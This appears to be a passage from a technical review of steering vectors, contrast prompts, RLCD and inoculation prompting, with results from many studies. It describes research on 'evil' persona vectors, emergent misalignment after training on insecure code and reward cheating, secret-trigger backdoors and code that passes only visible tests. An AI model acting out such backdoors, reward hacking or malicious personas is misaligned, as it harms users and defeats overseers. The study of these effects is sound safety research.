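AntiPaSTO beat simple prompting in every Gemma and Qwen model, though only by a few points at 4 billion parameters. Prompting won in Llama-3.1-8B. It also won, by 10.8 to 1.8, in an early version of OLMo-3-7B taken after its first round of instruction training.

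For the larger models, most random starting points failed, and Clark reports the best result from a limited search over settings. The persona prompts had no such search, and trying a few dozen wordings might have produced a better one. On the smaller models, the score typically varied by 5 to 7 points (one standard deviation) between three random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random starting point. For Gemma-3-1B the variation was 5.3, far too little to close the gap with prompting. On Qwen3-4B, AntiPaSTO led by 6.7, so a different seed might change the result. The score also fell from about 15 to below 1 when Clark applied the order limit from the beginning of training instead of halfway through.

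A short phrase like "You are honest" is also a weak baseline. Clark had GPT-4o mini write fuller prompts, describes AntiPaSTO as competitive with them, and reports that it won on five of the six values tested. These claims are much more modest than the sevenfold lead. Elsewhere in the paper, Clark lists a direct comparison with task-specific prompts as future work and says the method has only been shown to transfer within honesty, so it is unclear how far to trust either claim.

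Another claim is that steering works where prompting does not. OLMo-3-7B-Think, as described earlier, leaned the same way whether it was told to be honest or dishonest. The adapter did shift its honesty score, from −0.2 at the dishonest setting to 0.6 at the honest one. But scores unrelated to honesty rose even more over the same range, from −0.3 to 0.7 for correct sums and from 1.4 to 3.0 for arbitrary preferences.

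An example answer from the same model is even less convincing. The model was asked whether to tell the boss a white lie after arriving late from a party. The score for telling the lie was 1.125 at the setting meant to be honest, 0.625 with no steering and 1.0 at the dishonest setting. Clark describes the changes as smooth and monotonic (running in one direction), but both steered settings raised the score, and the model recommended lying in all three cases.

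### Does steering beat a prompt?

Wu and colleagues had already compared the two on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts, had a language model write a prompt for each, and built vectors for the same concepts in two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which drops to 0 if any one of them is 0. The average scores were:

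| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| Best form of fine-tuning tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained on examples | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.127 |

Prompting clearly performed best, and poorly chosen vector strengths can't explain the result, because Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each vector and concept separately. They also used the vectors to detect whether a text contained a concept, and on that task the mean difference ranked first, slightly ahead of prompting. The same direction was excellent for recognising a concept but poor for producing it, which is good support for Clark's objection to arithmetic vectors.

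However, these concepts differ from framing words because they come from automatic labels for patterns found inside Gemma, and many concern particular words or topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The ranking also depends on how well each method was applied. Sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into thousands of features, did badly in AxBench, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled their score by choosing better features to steer with.

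Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested behaviours at three levels of detail. In their personality examples, the broad level is to express independence, the middle level is to express it through choices made by oneself, and the exact level is to include the word "self-authored". They built their vectors from pairs of answers, with no framing words. These are the combined scores for Gemma 2 9B, from 0 to 4, averaged over personality, sentiment and language style:

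| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(In their text, Xu and colleagues give a lower figure of 2.76 for the mean difference on broad aims.)

Prompting scored 3.10 overall and the mean difference scored 1.98, but almost all of that gap comes from the column for exact wording. On broad aims the two were about equal, as they were in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A framing word such as "concise" or "honest" names a broad aim, so the broad-aims column is the most relevant to choosing one. Adding three worked examples put prompting ahead again in Qwen and Llama.

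A plain steering vector pushes every token equally, which may be why it fails on exact wording. An equal push may shift the tone of a whole answer but can't easily place one word at the right moment. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction in the prompt, and took the difference between the two sets of hidden states at every token. An instruction asking for sycophancy changed the hidden states a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

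Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a vector whose strength depends on the hidden state at each token. They report that it beat earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on adopting personas. They trained it on answers that the model gave under a steering prompt, and a judge model can first remove the unsuccessful ones. Someone still has to find words that work as a plain instruction, because the vector is trained to reproduce their effect.

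AntiPaSTO therefore beats short persona phrases on yes-or-no dilemmas in most of the small models tested, but internal steering does not beat prompting in general. *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026) describes prompting as competitive with common steering methods, and better in some settings, when text quality is considered as well as behaviour. A developer can test a framing word as an instruction in minutes. Building a vector makes more sense when the model ignores or refuses the word, or when the developer wants to adjust the strength by degrees. Tests of either method should include questions unrelated to the word.

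## How much that direction depends on the wording

Two people who build a steering vector for the same behaviour will write different prompts, and their vectors may end up almost at right angles to each other. Often the two vectors still steer the model about equally well. This is puzzling if a behaviour such as honesty is a single direction inside the model, because every good set of prompts should then lead to roughly that direction, and a vector pointing elsewhere should have little effect.

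Researchers usually measure how closely two vectors agree by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product, calculated as in the formula for rewordings, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). For the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) in the previous section, the dot product is 4 − 1 = 3 and each length is √5, so the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6.

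Low cosines are easy to misread because hidden states contain thousands of numbers. With 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, is therefore a weak match but very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Seven ways to prompt for one behaviour

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as whether the model would accept a change to its goals. Every question had one answer that fitted the behaviour and one that did not. The prompts combined up to three ingredients:

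- an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour
- five worked examples with their answers
- the answer to the question itself, already filled in

There are seven ways to include at least one of these. For each behaviour and prompt type, Braun and colleagues averaged the differences over 250 questions to get a vector, then tested it on 500 questions in a plain format. They measured how far steering widened the gap between the two answers' logits:

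effect = gap with steering − gap without steering

where the gap is the logit of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one. If the gap goes from 1.0 to 1.6, the effect is 0.6. If it falls to 0.7, the effect is −0.3 and steering has made the wanted answer less likely, although the model may still choose it.

All seven prompt types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. However, the effect went the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 29 to 43 percent across prompt types and from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours. For the six behaviours that responded worst, it was about half, and some prompt types had a negative effect on average.

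The vectors themselves agreed much less than their results did:

| Vectors compared | Range of cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| All seven prompt types | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| The four with the answer filled in | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| The three that stop before the answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| The three with a filled-in answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |

Random variation in the choice of questions does not explain these differences. When Braun and colleagues drew a fresh sample of 200 to 500 questions for the same prompt type, they got almost the same vector, with a cosine above 0.99. With only 5 to 30 questions, vectors for the same prompt type varied so much that the researchers could not tell the types apart. Someone who compares "honest" with "candid" using a dozen templates could therefore mistake noise for a difference between the words.

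Part of the disagreement comes from where in the text the researchers read the hidden state. If the prompt stops before the answer, the model is about to predict the answer letter, but if the prompt includes the answer, the model is predicting the text after it. Braun and colleagues suggest that these are different computations, which would give different vectors even if the wording of the instruction had no effect.

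The experiment also varied the format of the prompt more than its vocabulary. The closest thing to a framing word is the instruction, which in one example is to respond as someone "neutral and corrigible" (willing to accept changes to its goals). A pair of instructions can work about as well as a pair of answer letters, but this doesn't show that two different words for the same trait would work equally well.

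### Why some behaviours steer badly

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had already found wrong-way effects in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, which tested 40 sets of questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For several behaviours, steering shifted the models' answers to almost half of the questions in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Some of the variation had little to do with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues made "A" the wanted answer in half of the training questions and "B" in the other half, so that the letters would cancel out. The resulting vectors still worked better when the wanted answer was a particular letter, "B" for one behaviour and "A" for another. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", steering generally worked better towards "Yes". Correcting the model's preference for an option before steering would not remove this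 bias, because the bias is in how far the vector shifts the model towards an answer.

Persona phrases such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest" contain no answer letters, so they don't put those letters into the vector directly, but the test questions can still contain answer letters. If the good answer to every test question is "Yes", the developer may be measuring a push towards "Yes" rather than the intended behaviour.

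Behaviours that steered well in one of the two models tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the set of questions. Braun and colleagues' results fit this, since their seven prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Steering may fail on a set because the model has no single direction for the behaviour or because the questions are poor, and these comparisons cannot show which.

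Braun and colleagues found that two measurements taken before any steering predict how well a behaviour will respond to it. One is agreement, the average cosine between each question's difference and the final vector. For example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the vector leaves out most of each difference.

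The other is separation. Braun and colleagues draw a line through the average hidden state for the wanted answers and the average for the unwanted ones, and find where each individual state falls along it. They then compute

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages along the line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations around them. Suppose the averages are 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and if both are 2, d′ is 1. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a cut-off halfway between the averages would put about 2 percent of states on the wrong side when d′ is 4 and about 31 percent when d′ is 1.

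Behaviours with high agreement and clear separation had larger effects and fewer questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, online in 2026), extends this work and recommends the measurements as a practical diagnostic. Braun argues that adding one fixed vector is too simple a change for behaviours that the model does not represent along a straight line. The thesis uses the same model and 36 behaviours, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results.

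The measurements predict which behaviours will steer well, but it is less certain that they can pick the best wording for one behaviour. The agreement score is also informative only when the templates are varied. Using the same sentence 250 times would make every difference identical and the agreement perfect, even if the sentence changed formality as much as honesty.

### Why different vectors can act alike

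In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a mathematical argument that many different vectors produce the same outputs, so nobody can infer the one true direction for a trait from a model's behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the observations cannot determine it.

For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly

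change in logits ≈ α J v

where α is the strength, v the steering vector and J the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit rises as each number in the hidden state increases. Suppose that some direction v₀ has no effect on any logit, so that J v₀ = 0. Then

J (v + v₀) = J v + J v₀ = J v

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which makes the number of equivalent vectors infinite.

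If a hidden state had three numbers and the later layers ignored the third, the vectors (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) would have the same effect on every answer, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.37.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the model's calculations are smooth enough for the linear formula to hold nearby, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of the trait to produce different hidden states, and that steering has some effect on the output. Their argument also requires that some directions in the hidden state have no effect on the later layers' output, and that these directions are the same for every prompt. This isn't guaranteed, because a model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand numbers in its hidden state, so every one of those numbers could affect some logit.

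To estimate how many directions the later layers ignore, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected hidden states from 200 prompts. The states varied noticeably in 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. But 200 states cannot vary in more than 200 directions, so at least 90 percent of the directions in each model would have shown no variation whatever the prompts. Changing a state along a direction in which states rarely vary may also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones the later layers ignore.

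They also tested the idea on behaviour by building vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, adding random vectors at right angles to them, and having classifiers score the answers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19. The random vectors had a length of 1, so a small difference would be expected if the steering vector was much longer.

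Another comparison used two vectors for each trait, the mean difference and the first principal component. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded about 0.25. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors pointed in partly opposite directions but gave similar sentiment scores.

The result may only mean that the vectors had weak effects. A principal component has an arbitrary sign (see the previous section), so unless someone had corrected the signs, about half of the ten components should have pushed the trait the wrong way. Strong vectors would then have produced large gaps. In a further test with new topics and genres, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like the ones used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but d is divided by the spread of the scores, so noise would normally make it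 smaller.

The logits give the clearest evidence that the later layers do not ignore these extra vectors. Here the added vector was at right angles to the steering vector and equally long:

| Model and trait | Change in logits from steering | Further change from the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
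| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 |

In Qwen, the added vector changed the logits about as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more. This is unsurprising, because the replacement removes the effect of steering and adds a random effect. For formality in Qwen, two independent changes of 43.7 and 40.9 would combine to about 60, close to the measured 57.8.

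A simpler explanation for the matching scores is that a formality score doesn't measure most differences between texts. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the added vector spreads its effect over many tokens without consistently pushing the trait in one direction. If so, two vectors can make answers equally formal and still produce different answers.

This affects which tests could tell the vectors apart. If a direction had no effect on the later layers for any prompt, no test of outputs could detect it in a vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath propose adding requirements beyond behaviour, such as that the vector use few components or stay the same across different kinds of prompt, but they did not test whether this would identify a single vector. If the vectors only tie on one score, ordinary tests may be enough, such as comparing them on unrelated questions, at greater strengths or on finer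 aspects of the trait. A developer could also compare how well each vector detects the trait in new text, since a vector can steer well and still be a poor detector.

### Pairs that change more than the trait

The prompts in this experiment are a warning to anyone writing contrast pairs. Some of them, in paraphrase, are:

| Trait | High end | Low end | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Write a professional email summing up the quarter's performance | Text a friend about how the quarter went | Reader, medium and probably length |
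| Truthfulness | Give an accurate summary of an event | Invent believable details about it | Summarising becomes inventing |
| Politeness | Reply tactfully to a colleague's criticism | Reply bluntly to a critic | The critic may not be a colleague |
| Sentiment | Review a product you loved | Review a product you disliked | Little else |

The formality pair fails the rough test from the start of this report because swapping the ends changes the task. A vector from this pair would also contain the differences between email and text messages and between business and friendship. If most of the 50 pairs for a trait match a work task with a private one, averaging will preserve those differences. "Write a formal email about the quarter" and "Write an informal email about the quarter" would isolate formality much better.

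Loosely matched pairs could also explain some of the puzzling results. A vector that mostly captures differences in medium and audience might change formality only slightly, and two weak vectors will get similar formality scores whatever their directions. Repeating the experiment with tightly matched pairs would show how much of the equivalence remains.

### Who writes the prompts and what form they take

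Many developers leave the writing of contrast pairs to a language model. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, tested how much the choice of that model matters. They built vectors for ten personality traits, such as "outgoing" and "careless", by the method described earlier for persona vectors. They then changed only the model that wrote the pairs and used the vectors to steer Llama 3 8B. The average scores on PersonalityBench, a test of how well answers express a given trait, were:

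| Model that wrote the prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1B | 8.93 |

A simple prompt without steering scored 8.39. All four sets of prompts beat it, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the method works whichever model writes the prompts. But the smallest model's prompts scored 0.67 points lower than Claude's, which is over half of Claude's 1.21-point lead over the simple prompt. The test covers one steered model and gives only averages, so the differences between neighbouring rows may not be reliable. Still, scores rise with each larger prompt-writing model, which suggests using a strong model to write the prompts when one is available.

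The choice of layer and trait can matter more than who wrote the prompts. When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B towards "careless", the trait scored 84 out of 100 at layer 20 but only 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25. Someone who compared candidate words at layer 15 might therefore reject one that works well at layer 20. At layer 20 and the same strength, "self-interested" reached only 11, while "dependable" scored 94, the same as without steering.

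The form of the text is another choice. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, built "evil" vectors for OLMo-3-7B, an open model that had not yet been through instruction training. Such a model only continues text, so they invented a character called Alex. A description stated what kind of person Alex was and asked what he would do in some situation, a dialogue gave Alex lines to speak, and a narration told a story about him. They tested every vector on all three forms. Without steering, the average evil score was below 2 out of 100, and steering raised it by these amounts:

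| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

The form used for testing mattered more than the form used to build the vector. Every vector worked best on dialogue and worst on narration, and the one built from dialogue was the weakest of the four on dialogue. All the increases except the 3.7 were too large to be due to chance. They varied widely from answer to answer, with standard deviations between 18 and 35 points, so an average increase of 10 does not mean that every answer became slightly more evil.

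A judge model can also give equal scores to different kinds of evil, such as lying for money and cruelty for pleasure, which are different problems for a developer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that each form brought out distinct aspects of the trait. In a related analysis of answers to the description prompts, they separated harm as a means to an end from harm done for pleasure, and found that harm for pleasure became more common as the model's training progressed.

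A vector can be far from the best direction and still have a useful effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built vectors from versions of the model saved at many points during its main training. Vectors from the earliest usable versions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final vector. They could still steer the finished chat model, though generally less strongly than later vectors.

Tan and colleagues found similar limits when they changed the prompt. They built vectors with an ordinary prompt, then used them with added text that asked for more or less of the behaviour. The behaviours that had steered well before still tended to do so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the added text had changed the model's usual behaviour a lot. This is inconvenient because developers often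 want to steer a model when it does not behave as they would like.

### What else changes in the answer

Two wordings that steer a behaviour equally well may differ in their off-target effects. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined these effects by steering Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B towards and away from 11 behaviours, such as preferring an immediate reward to a larger one later. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated steered and unsteered answers from 0 to 2 on 15 qualities of the writing, such as formality and ambiguity.

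Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and quality, 424 showed a statistically significant change. With hundreds of questions per behaviour, even a small change can be significant, so the consistency of the direction is more informative:

| Quality | Share of tests where steering raised it | Share where steering lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 94% | – |
| Contradiction | 91% | – |
| Use of metaphor | 76% | – |
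| Repetition | 61% | – |
| Formality | 30% | 46% |
| Evidence for claims | 33% | 49% |

(Only the share of increases is shown for the first four qualities.)

Other effects depended on the model. Steered answers contained deeper reasoning in Qwen but shallower reasoning in Llama and Gemma. Ratings of reasoning depth tend to rise with answer length, so length may explain part of that difference.

The increase in ambiguity and contradiction may come from pushing the hidden states far from their usual values. It probably does not come from the meaning of any particular behaviour, because the results combine steering in both directions. Most effects also grew with the strength of steering, which is consistent with this explanation. Comparing them with the effects of a random vector of equal length would test whether the size of the push is enough to cause the increase.

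Perplexity, a common check for damage, measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It would have missed most of these changes, since its correlation with the 15 qualities never exceeded 0.38. The judge model is also imperfect. Adarsh and colleagues compared it with one human reader and kept only the qualities on which the two agreed at least moderately.

They then tried to undo the damage by also adding a mean-difference vector for the affected quality, such as one built from formal and informal answers. The correction returned the rating to its original level in 78 percent of cases. In about 93 percent of those successes, the model still preferred the answer that steering had favoured.

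These figures are close to a best case, because Adarsh and colleagues attempted the correction only where a rating had swung from one end of the scale to the other, and they raised its strength until it succeeded or they had tried every setting. Removing excess reasoning worked in 96 percent of cases, but restoring lost reasoning worked in only 63 percent. When they restored formality in Qwen, the model kept the steered preference only 61 percent of the time. A person who read 484 of the corrected answers found 74 percent free of obvious faults, and repetition was the most common fault.

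Their vectors came from pairs of answers, so the experiment does not show which framing words cause the fewest side effects. Braun and colleagues also do not establish how their seven prompt types affect a model's general abilities. If two words steer equally well, their scores for the intended behaviour will be the same, so a developer choosing between them should compare complete answers for clarity, consistency and evidence.

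## Framing words in training data

Framing words in training data can have opposite effects. In RLCD, the developer deletes the words before training, and the model learns to show the desired behaviour by default. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the words in the prompts during training, and the model later shows the named behaviour less than it otherwise would.

### How RLCD labels answers without reading them

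When Yang and colleagues published RLCD in 2023, developers usually made chatbots more helpful or less harmful by paying people to compare pairs of answers. A cheaper method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), used a language model to compare the answers instead. Both answers came from the same prompt, so they were often about equally good, which made choosing between them close to a guess. In one example, a user wants to make an insulting claim about somebody. Both replies from LLaMA-7B go along with this, yet the model gave one a 58 percent probability of being better.

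RLCD makes the two answers differ from the start:

1. Take a conversation that is waiting for the assistant's reply and make two copies. Add a description of a good reply to one and of a bad reply to the other.
2. Run a model that has had no safety training on both copies.
3. Label the reply to the positive copy as better, without reading either reply.
4. Train a preference model on many such pairs, so that it gives the replies labelled as better a higher score.
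5. Let the model that needs improving answer ordinary conversations, without the descriptions. Use the preference model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Yang and colleagues used about 40,000 conversations for each of three tasks. They put the description in brackets just before the reply, except for story outlines, where it formed the reply's opening words. Some of the pairs were:

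| Task | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (16 pairs) | helpful, honest, inoffensive response | unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response |
| Harmlessness | innocent response | prejudiced response |
| Helpfulness (1 pair) | giving a helpful response | giving an unhelpful response |
| Story outlines (3 pairs) | Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns | Here is a very generic outline |

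To sharpen the contrast in the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks, they also gave the assistant's earlier turns the opposite description. In the positive copy, they labelled the assistant "toxic" in its earlier turns and "inoffensive" in the final one.

The choice of words had side effects. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness because the model quickly learned to raise its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". They also tried four pairs that named only harmlessness and its near-synonyms, without "helpful". The trained model still beat its rivals on harmlessness, but it often gave irrelevant replies, since a meaningless answer can't do much harm.

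### What RLCD gained

Every run trained LLaMA-7B, using training pairs written by either LLaMA-7B or the larger LLaMA-30B. People compared 200 pairs of final answers for each row and task below. Each cell lists RLCD's score first, and the two scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. "Positive answers only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the replies to the positive copies.

| Pairs written by | RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
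|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 5.62 / 3.38 | 5.88 / 3.12 | 5.97 / 3.03 |
| LLaMA-7B | Positive answers only | 4.51 / 4.49 | 5.73 / 3.27 | 5.67 / 3.33 |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 4.71 / 4.29 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 4.76 / 4.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | Positive answers only | 4.80 / 4.20 | 5.72 / 3.28 | 5.78 / 3.22 |

Comparing RLCD with training on positive answers alone is the best available test of what the undesired word adds, although the training method also differs. RLCD's gain was large for helpfulness and outlines. For harmlessness with the smaller model, people saw no difference, but GPT-4 preferred RLCD's answers 70 percent of the time.

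Part of the gain in helpfulness may come from length. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the model trained on positive answers named only the light bulb, while RLCD's model wrote a long paragraph that also credited him with the video camera, which he did not invent. A model trained on a contrast between "helpful" and "unhelpful" could easily learn to write more without learning to be accurate.

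The preference models predicted human judgments of harm poorly. On human-labelled pairs, the RLCD model agreed with people 52 percent of the time when LLaMA-7B had written its training data and 56 percent when LLaMA-30B had. The RLAIF model agreed 36 and 46 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model choosing the "less harmful" reply may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one.

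### A clear contrast or a difficult example

Two answers can also differ too obviously. In the usual form of preference training, the model gives each reply a score s, and the probability it assigns to the reply labelled as better is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋)))

Each pair then changes the scores in proportion to 1 − P. The effect is strong when the scores are equal and P is 50 percent, but almost nothing once the gap between them reaches 4 and P is 98 percent. A preference model trained only on pairs that set a polite refusal against open encouragement to commit a crime may reach that gap without learning to tell a good refusal from a preachy one.

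A model would learn finer distinctions from closer pairs, but only if the labels were reliable. If 4 labels out of 10 are wrong, they roughly cancel 4 of the 6 correct ones. RLCD uses easier examples to get more accurate labels.

To test whether this trade-off was worthwhile, Yang and colleagues had a language model relabel the same pairs of replies. With LLaMA-7B as the labeller, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86 percent of comparisons for both harmlessness and helpfulness, and 89 percent for outlines. With LLaMA-30B, the figures fell to 55, 47 and 36 percent. For outlines, then, labels from a model that can judge them well work better than labels based on the prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers with a strong judge could generate closer pairs. One way might be to use a milder undesired word, such as "brusque" instead of "toxic", but they did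 not try this.

### Why naming a fault can stop a model learning it

Inoculation prompting is used when the answers in the training data combine something useful with something unwanted, such as working code that cheats on its tests. Tan and colleagues argue from their experiment with capitalised Spanish that the added prompt reduces the pressure on the model to change.

The arithmetic of fine-tuning shows what this pressure is. For each token of a training answer, the push on that token's logit is proportional to

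1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives the token. Suppose a training answer begins with the Spanish word "La", and the model gives it a probability of 1 percent after an English question. The push is 0.99. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, the probability might be 90 percent, which reduces the push to 0.10. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the push towards capitals remains strong.

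Tan and colleagues tracked this process in Qwen2.5-7B, using questions such as what the common word for H₂O is. When they inoculated against Spanish, the capitalised English answer "WATER" soon became highly probable, while the probability of the uncapitalised Spanish answer "Agua" rose at first but quickly levelled off.

Researchers also tested whether framing words work through what the model already associates with them. They first taught the model to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" in the prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model had no particular association with "You are Alice", and the same training made it answer in German as Bob too. In a similar experiment with capital letters, the Alice prompt, which relied on a learned association,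 had a weaker effect than a direct instruction.

This process does not distinguish wanted traits from unwanted ones. When Tan and colleagues named capitals instead of Spanish in the training prompt, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. A developer who trains a model on honest answers with "You are honest" in every prompt might therefore make it less honest by default than if they had used the same answers without the phrase.

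The results also depend on the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B gave capitalised English answers 35 percent of the time with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Adding "Be concise." raised this to 75 percent.

### Which words prevent broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a narrow fault, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by expressing hostility to humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues produced it in GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and expressions of odd but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

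Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, including writing insecure code, so this wording would not help a developer who wanted secure code. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as reporting that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in production training where models had learned to cheat for rewards.

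For insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared four prompts:

| Type | Prompt during training | Prevented broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| General | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | Yes |
| Specific | The model writes code that often has a subtle error, but is helpful, honest and harmless otherwise | Yes |
| Placebo | The model writes code and notices that users often want code, but is helpful, honest and harmless otherwise | No |
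| Irrelevant | A meaningless string of characters | No |

(The specific and placebo prompts are in paraphrase.)

The placebo closely matches the specific prompt but leaves out the subtle error. This is good evidence that the prompt must describe the behaviour, and that changing the prompt between training and testing is not enough. The specific prompt also worked without any word for malice, so an accurate description of the fault can work as well as a word of blame.

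Replacing a word with a near-synonym can make a large difference. "You are malicious" reduced the misalignment to almost zero, but "You are evil" was much less effective. Tan and colleagues found this surprising and do not explain it.

The description must also include the conditions under which the behaviour appears. In another experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a secret trigger appeared in the user's message. The general prompt about malice did little to stop the trigger from working. A prompt that described the model as behaving unusually whenever the message contained an unusual token was effective, although it named neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

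One result doesn't fit the rule about description. Tan and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to love owls. The share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from 10 to 25 percent, an effect known as subliminal learning. The prompts "You love owls" and "You hate owls" both prevented the rise, but "You love birds" did not. Here the word "owl" seems to matter more than the meaning of the sentence. Tan and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and a preference learned from numbers may be a special case.

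### Choosing a prompt by elicitation strength

Because the prompt works by making the trait expected, a developer can screen candidate prompts before any training. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the trait in the untrained model, which is its elicitation strength, and training with the strongest one.

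They tested the rule by training with many prompts and comparing each one's elicitation strength with how well it suppressed the trait. The correlations between the two were:

| Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Hostile replies on Reddit | Qwen2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
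| Agreeing with wrong answers in maths | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Qwen2 7B base | None, because no prompt brought out the trait |

These correlations probably overstate how well the rule ranks good candidates. Wichers and colleagues included neutral and unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", which neither elicit the trait nor suppress it. A group of ineffective prompts at one end can produce a high correlation even if the rule can't rank the good candidates.

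The maths results show this problem. The prompts that elicited no extra sycophancy all failed, so the rule removed the worst candidates. But three prompts that elicited a lot of it also worked badly. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was effective, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less so. Instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but not its agreement with wrong answers. Both are parts of what people call sycophancy, but a prompt that names one may not affect the other.

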